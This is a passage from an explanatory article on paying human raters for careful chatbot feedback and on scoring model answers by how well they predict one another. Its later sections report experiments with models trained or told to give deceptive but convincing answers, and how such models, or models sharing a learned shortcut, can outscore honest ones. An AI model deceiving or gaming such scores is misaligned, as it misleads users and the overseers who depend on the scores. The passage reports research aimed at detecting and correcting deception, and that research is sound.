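Gao and colleagues propose a simpler rule: pay a fixed amount whenever the company doesn't verify the answer. Ana then gains nothing by matching other raters, so her best choice no longer depends on what they do. Suppose a point is worth $10 and checking the facts takes effort she values at 50 cents. With fixed pay, she will check them if the company verifies more than 17% of answers. With peer prediction on the unverified answers, the company would have to verify 65% to get her to start checking before other raters do, or 52% to make careful rating the better-paid equilibrium.

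The paper proves that, under its assumptions, fixed pay never needs more spot checks than peer prediction to make honesty the best choice. This holds for every mechanism of this general kind that the researchers knew of. The proof considers only the number of checks and ignores the cost of the rewards, so it suits grades or points better than cash. Lehmann also recommends scoring people against the truth whenever there is some chance of learning it.

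Peer prediction has an advantage if most raters are already careful. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures a scoring rule by the share of reports a company would have to spot-check to motivate raters equally well. In a simplified version of this comparison, if everyone else checks facts, a peer score of 0.18 gives Ana as much incentive as she would have if the company spot-checked 60% of answers at the same stake. But if everyone else judges tone, the peer score gives her a reason to stop checking facts.

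### Removing a known shortcut

A company that knows which shortcut raters use can adjust for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting crowdworkers who copy a language model's answers. The company generates its own answers with a language model and compares workers' responses only within groups of questions that the model answered the same way.

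The same method would work for tone. The company could label each answer as confident or not, then choose Ana's and Ben's unrelated answers from the same group as the answer they share. If both judged tone, they would agree about 90.5% of the time on both shared and unrelated answers, so they would score 0. If both checked facts, they would still score 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheats, including some that copied GPT-4. On average, the method scored a random human labeller above a random cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the Correlated Agreement mechanism. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the figures were at most 77% and 43%.

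The method is less reliable against a worker who mixes the model's answers with her own judgment. It also works only for shortcuts the company can measure, such as tone, length and the number of links. The company can't adjust for a false belief that it doesn't know its raters share.

### What people did in experiments

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction as an online game with about 2,000 paid workers. In each round, the players imagined visiting the same house on Halloween, and each secretly received one sweet. There were two types of house. One gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player then told a clown which sweet she had received, truthfully or not, and the clown paid her based on her claim and those of other players.

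Under the first payment rule, honest groups of three could expect 91 cents per player per round, but each player earned $1.50 if all three claimed to have M&M's. By the end of 20 rounds, all the players were doing this in about 46% of games, and they were all honest in only about 5%. A second rule paid the same for agreeing on either sweet, and 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears. Two other, more complicated rules for groups of four made such coordination rare, but no game ended with everyone being honest. When the researchers paid a fixed 90 cents per round instead, two-thirds of players were honest throughout.

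The experiment shows that peer prediction can make people less honest than fixed pay does. But honesty was easy in the game, because seeing a sweet takes no effort, whereas checking a chatbot's answer does. Players also stayed in the same group and saw a summary of the others' past claims, which made coordination easier. The experiment used rules from the same family as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's, so it doesn't test later mechanisms that pay nothing for always giving the same report.

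Peer prediction worked better in a field experiment in India. In *Paying for the Truth*, farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would determine cash prizes. Without payments for truthful reports, they favoured family and friends. Peer-prediction payments improved the reports about as much as payments based on later verification did. The farmers knew the truth but had a reason to hide it, like the psychologists in the survey of research practices, so the result may not carry over to chatbot users.

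Lehmann describes another encouraging result, from a trial in which 1,284 online participants made forecasts. The researchers told one group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of people with a proven record. This group was significantly more accurate than participants with no such incentive. Its members may have assumed that the experts' forecasts would be close to the truth, and that the best way to match them was to think hard about the question. A company could reward raters for matching trusted experts instead of one another.

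### Test questions and planted errors

Companies that pay annotators can mix in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have clear answers and look like the rest. They had 90 online workers choose the safer of two answers in nine tasks, two of which were tests. Workers who passed both tests got a bonus worth half their base pay.

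For half of the workers, the tests looked like ordinary tasks. Those who passed both tests chose correctly on 92.2% of the other tasks, compared with 81.1% for those who failed at least one. For the other half, the tests contained an obvious instruction, such as "Please select Response 1", and the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Hidden tests may therefore be better at identifying careless workers, although the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every worker could earn it.

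For the hidden tests, the researchers chose pairs of answers where a reward model gave one answer a probability close to 1 of being better. Such tests can catch inattention, but they probably won't show whether an annotator can spot a plausible wrong date. They may also favour annotators who share the reward model's biases.

Another way to monitor annotators is to repeat questions and check whether their answers are consistent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this when annotators can reasonably prefer different answers. But consistency is a poor test of accuracy. If Ana judged by tone, and any errors she made in reading it were independent each time, she would still give the same verdict about 90% of the time.

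The study also compares two ways of paying annotators for quality: a single bonus for passing a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with measured quality. With a single bonus, annotators can save effort by doing just well enough to pass. In the study's model, the company does worse because it can't observe quality directly. Quadrupling the number of test questions cuts this loss to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a single bonus.

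Rewarding people for accuracy gets more expensive as chatbots improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who review an AI's work but can accept it without checking. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful review at 50 cents, and that careful review catches 80% of errors and never introduces new ones. If 1% of the AI's answers are wrong, careful review raises the share of correct final answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The reward for each correct answer would have to be at least $62.50 to justify the effort, and the company would pay it almost every time. If only 0.1% of answers were wrong, the reward would have to be at least $625.

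Yin and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any scheme in which pay depends only on accuracy and never falls when a person gets more answers right. This includes paying for accuracy on random spot checks. They solve it by planting errors in a small share of answers and paying a bonus for each one corrected. If the company planted errors in 5% of answers, a bonus of $12.50 would be enough in this example, at an average cost of 50 cents per answer. Thumbs ratings would need an extra safeguard, because a user could flag every planted error by pressing thumbs-down on every answer. The company could pay the bonus only if the user also identified what was wrong.

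A company shouldn't plant errors in answers to its users' real questions, since someone might act on a wrong dose before learning it was a test. Yin and colleagues also suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Paid reviewers could judge these mistakes without anyone acting on them.

### What a consumer product could use

Small fixed rewards, such as free credits, would probably bring in more ratings, but not more careful ones. A company could instead reward users only for corrections it has verified. For example, a historian could report that the Swiss date is wrong and link to a source, and the company would need to check only that claim. This would require no second rater and no effort from users who didn't know the answer. The company would still have to sort through mistaken reports, and it wouldn't hear about errors that nobody noticed.

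Reputation weights let the company count some users' ratings more than others'. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls a system truthful if honest feedback earns workers more long-term influence or pay than misreporting does. Most chatbot users probably don't care how much influence their ratings have. Those who do may want to promote a product or a cause.

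Weights can still filter out careless ratings, but a company would rarely have enough verified ratings from one person to calculate that person's weight. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a day and rates 0.6% of the replies, the rate Nam and colleagues found. She would give about 44 ratings a year. If the company verified one in a hundred of the answers she rated, it could check one of her ratings less than once every two years.

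Cai and Li avoid verifying each user's ratings by having a stronger and a weaker model write the two answers in a side-by-side vote. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless ones choose at random. Suppose attentive users choose it 70% of the time. If the company kept only users who chose it at least 12 times in 20 votes, it would keep about 89% of attentive users and 25% of careless ones. This filter is practical for users who vote often. But if the stronger model tends to write the more confident answer, the filter would also keep people who always choose that answer. It might also remove an expert who noticed the stronger model's mistakes.

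A standing panel of users paid to rate other people's answers is the most suitable option for measuring accuracy. The company could show several members the same answer, with private details removed, and give them time and access to sources. It could pay a fixed fee for each rating, plus a bonus based on spot checks and on whether members catch old errors mixed in with the other answers.

Suppose 500 panel members each rate 40 answers a month, and five people rate each answer. The panel would cover 4,000 answers a month. Verifying 5% of them, or 200 answers, would take about 83 hours at 25 minutes each. Each member would have about two verified ratings a month, so the company should base bonuses on several months of results. The company would still need the original user's rating to find out whether the answer met her needs.

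## Scoring model answers by how well they predict one another

Many of the obstacles in the last section arise because people may ignore their scores and each answer usually has only one reader. A company can easily have several models answer the same question and train them on their scores. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore apply peer prediction to models' answers instead of people's ratings. They hope to evaluate and train models on questions too hard for anyone available to mark.

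The method relies on the idea that people who know more can often predict the mistakes of people who know less. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect others to say four.

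### How the score works

Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. The method then takes the answers in pairs, with one as the *source* and the other as the *target*. Another model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of the target's exact text, once without seeing the source and once after reading it. The source earns

$$\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log P(\text{target})$$

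The expert also receives three earlier questions with the same models' answers, which show how those models tend to respond. Each participant's score is the sum over all targets and experts. The method uses no answer key and does not require the expert to judge which answer is right.

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that model B will give 1971 as the year Swiss women got the vote, and a 50% chance that it will give 1959. If model A answers 1971, the expert changes these figures to 60% and 25%. If A answers 1959, the expert changes them to 10% and 80%. With natural logarithms, A's scores are as follows.

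| | B answers 1971 | B answers 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| A answers 1971 | ln(0.60/0.20) = +1.10 | ln(0.25/0.50) = −0.69 |
| A answers 1959 | ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 | ln(0.80/0.50) = +0.47 |

Agreement on 1971 scores higher because the expert assigned that answer a lower probability. If the other models split evenly between the two dates, the right answer scores 0.20 on average and the wrong one −0.11.

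Real answers run to hundreds of words, so the scores are larger and depend mostly on the reasoning. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, three models explain when a legal rule about documents doesn't apply. One answer, which involves a professional mind-reader, lowers the expert's log-probability for another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, for a score of −16.4, and finishes last. But an answer that gives only one of the listed exceptions beats one that chooses "all of the above" by 34.9 to 33.8. Two accounts of Swiss history could likewise be mostly identical but differ in one date, and that difference might have little effect on the score.

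### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem assumes that all the models have a common prior, which the company doesn't need to know. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof applies the data processing inequality to the mutual information between the models' answers. The expert receives a logarithmic score for its forecasts, so it also does best by being honest.

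Models trained on different data may not share a prior. A second theorem covers this case if there are many participants and experts, all from the same diverse population, and if the differences between their beliefs are bounded. Honesty is then very likely to score almost as well as each participant's best strategy.

As with human raters, honest answers can still be wrong. Models that consistently relabelled all their answers could also score as well as honest ones, if the expert learned the relabelling.

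### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to between 34% and 43%. They then tried to restore its accuracy using DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
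|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.9% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Retraining worked better with this scoring method than when the same small model, or a judge with 7 billion parameters, graded the answers directly. However, it only restored accuracy that the retrained model had recently lost. The same training had little effect on models that hadn't been taught to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can correct a misconception from a model's original training.

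### Detecting deception and detecting error

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. They told some copies of a model to be informative and others to be wrong but convincing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

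Surprisingly, a wider gap in size between the expert and the source tended to make peer prediction more reliable, though results varied between models. Qiu and colleagues explain that a small expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the source. An honest source then helps it more, and a deceptive one does more harm. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model higher than the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions. A Qwen expert with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44.3%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

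The scores were a weaker guide to whether an individual answer was correct. Their correlation with correctness was highest, at 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. These correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no measure. When scores and accuracy were averaged by topic, their correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

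### When models share an error

A false answer can score well if enough other models give it. In the Swiss example, with the expert's estimates unchanged, 1959 becomes the higher-scoring answer once more than about 61% of the other models give that date. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar reversal in groups of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants mostly still scored higher.

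Models often make the same mistakes without any instruction to deceive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

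*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those figures probably overstate the problem. Each error is the difference between a model's forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether combining answers from five open models could make up for such errors. Their methods included majority votes, votes weighted by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule. No method consistently beat a single answer. The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the truth. They tended to agree even when they had to pick A, B, C or D after reading a string of random characters, so some of their agreement reflects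 shared habits rather than knowledge.

The study didn't test Qiu and colleagues' score, which measures how much one answer helps to predict another rather than how many models agree. But the score has the same weakness if a small expert doesn't know a popular misconception. Reading the misconception in one answer then helps the expert predict it in the next, so the misconception earns points.

Models share errors less often in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and 6 of 198 hard science questions. The paper excludes two of these six cases and traces the other four to conventions or rules of thumb that all the models had learned. Agreement seems to be a much better sign of accuracy in mathematics than in general knowledge, which matches the pattern in Qiu and colleagues' scores.

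### Evidence from related methods

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to training without an answer key. The researchers had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They measured how well each answer predicted the final one and used the result to adjust training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test, and the gains levelled off with repeated training. The method gives more weight to answers that predict the final one poorly, whereas Qiu and colleagues' method favours good predictors, so the study doesn't replicate their result.

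Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that such training can work because the pretrained model already contains the information needed to improve, and training searches for a set of answers that fit together well according to that model. Their theory predicts success when the model's original beliefs are close to the truth. If the model has mostly learned, wrongly, that Swiss women got the vote in 1959, that date may still fit its other answers well.

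A search for answers that fit together can also settle on the wrong pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods for getting true-or-false judgments from a model without labelled examples. In one test, they gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Adding the character made the methods less accurate. In another test, most methods sorted statements by political leaning instead of factual accuracy. None of the methods was reliable. Qiu and colleagues' score is a different method, but it could have a similar fault if political leaning is easier to predict from one answer to the next than accuracy is.

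### Whether training leads to honesty

The existence of an honest equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will make dishonest models honest. The retraining experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the researchers trained one model on a fixed set of scored pairs and kept the other participants and the expert the same.

If a company repeatedly trained all the participating models on new scores, they might learn a shared shortcut, much as human raters can come to judge tone instead of facts. Putting a stock phrase in every answer would not raise their scores, because the small expert model would predict the phrase anyway. But if they all gave the most famous date associated with each event, their scores could rise, because the date would change from question to question and one model's answer would help the expert predict the others'.

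*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* addresses part of this problem with a determinant-based score, like Kong's. It proves that models that adjust their reports over many rounds have *sublinear regret*, meaning that their average shortfall against a benchmark strategy shrinks towards zero. The models aren't retrained, so the proof doesn't cover the kind of training Qiu and colleagues used.

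### What users can contribute

Users can supply realistic questions. Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from academic tests, and the scores worked best in mathematics and science. Before training on such scores, a company should compare them with checked answers to questions its own users ask. If the scores favour wrong answers on some topics, the company can leave those topics out of training.

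Users can also dispute answers on which the models agree. Suppose four models agree on 9,500 answers, of which 2% are wrong. Checking 336 of them at random would find about seven errors. If users disputed 30% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones, the company would receive 336 disputes, and checking those would find 57 errors. Ordinary thumbs-down ratings are unlikely to be this selective, but corrections that identify a mistake and link to a source might be.

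Users' most distinctive contribution is information that the models don't have, such as whether a repair lasted or a booking exists. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest adding people to the group of participants, partly to make it more diverse. But they acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to report something that nobody else knows, because it doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. They propose using a large and diverse group, so that a participant can't be sure that nobody else has the same information. They call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

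A traveller at an airport may be the only person who knows that her booking doesn't exist. If five models have all said the booking succeeded, her report could score lowest of the six. The company should check with the airline instead of scoring her report against the models' answers.
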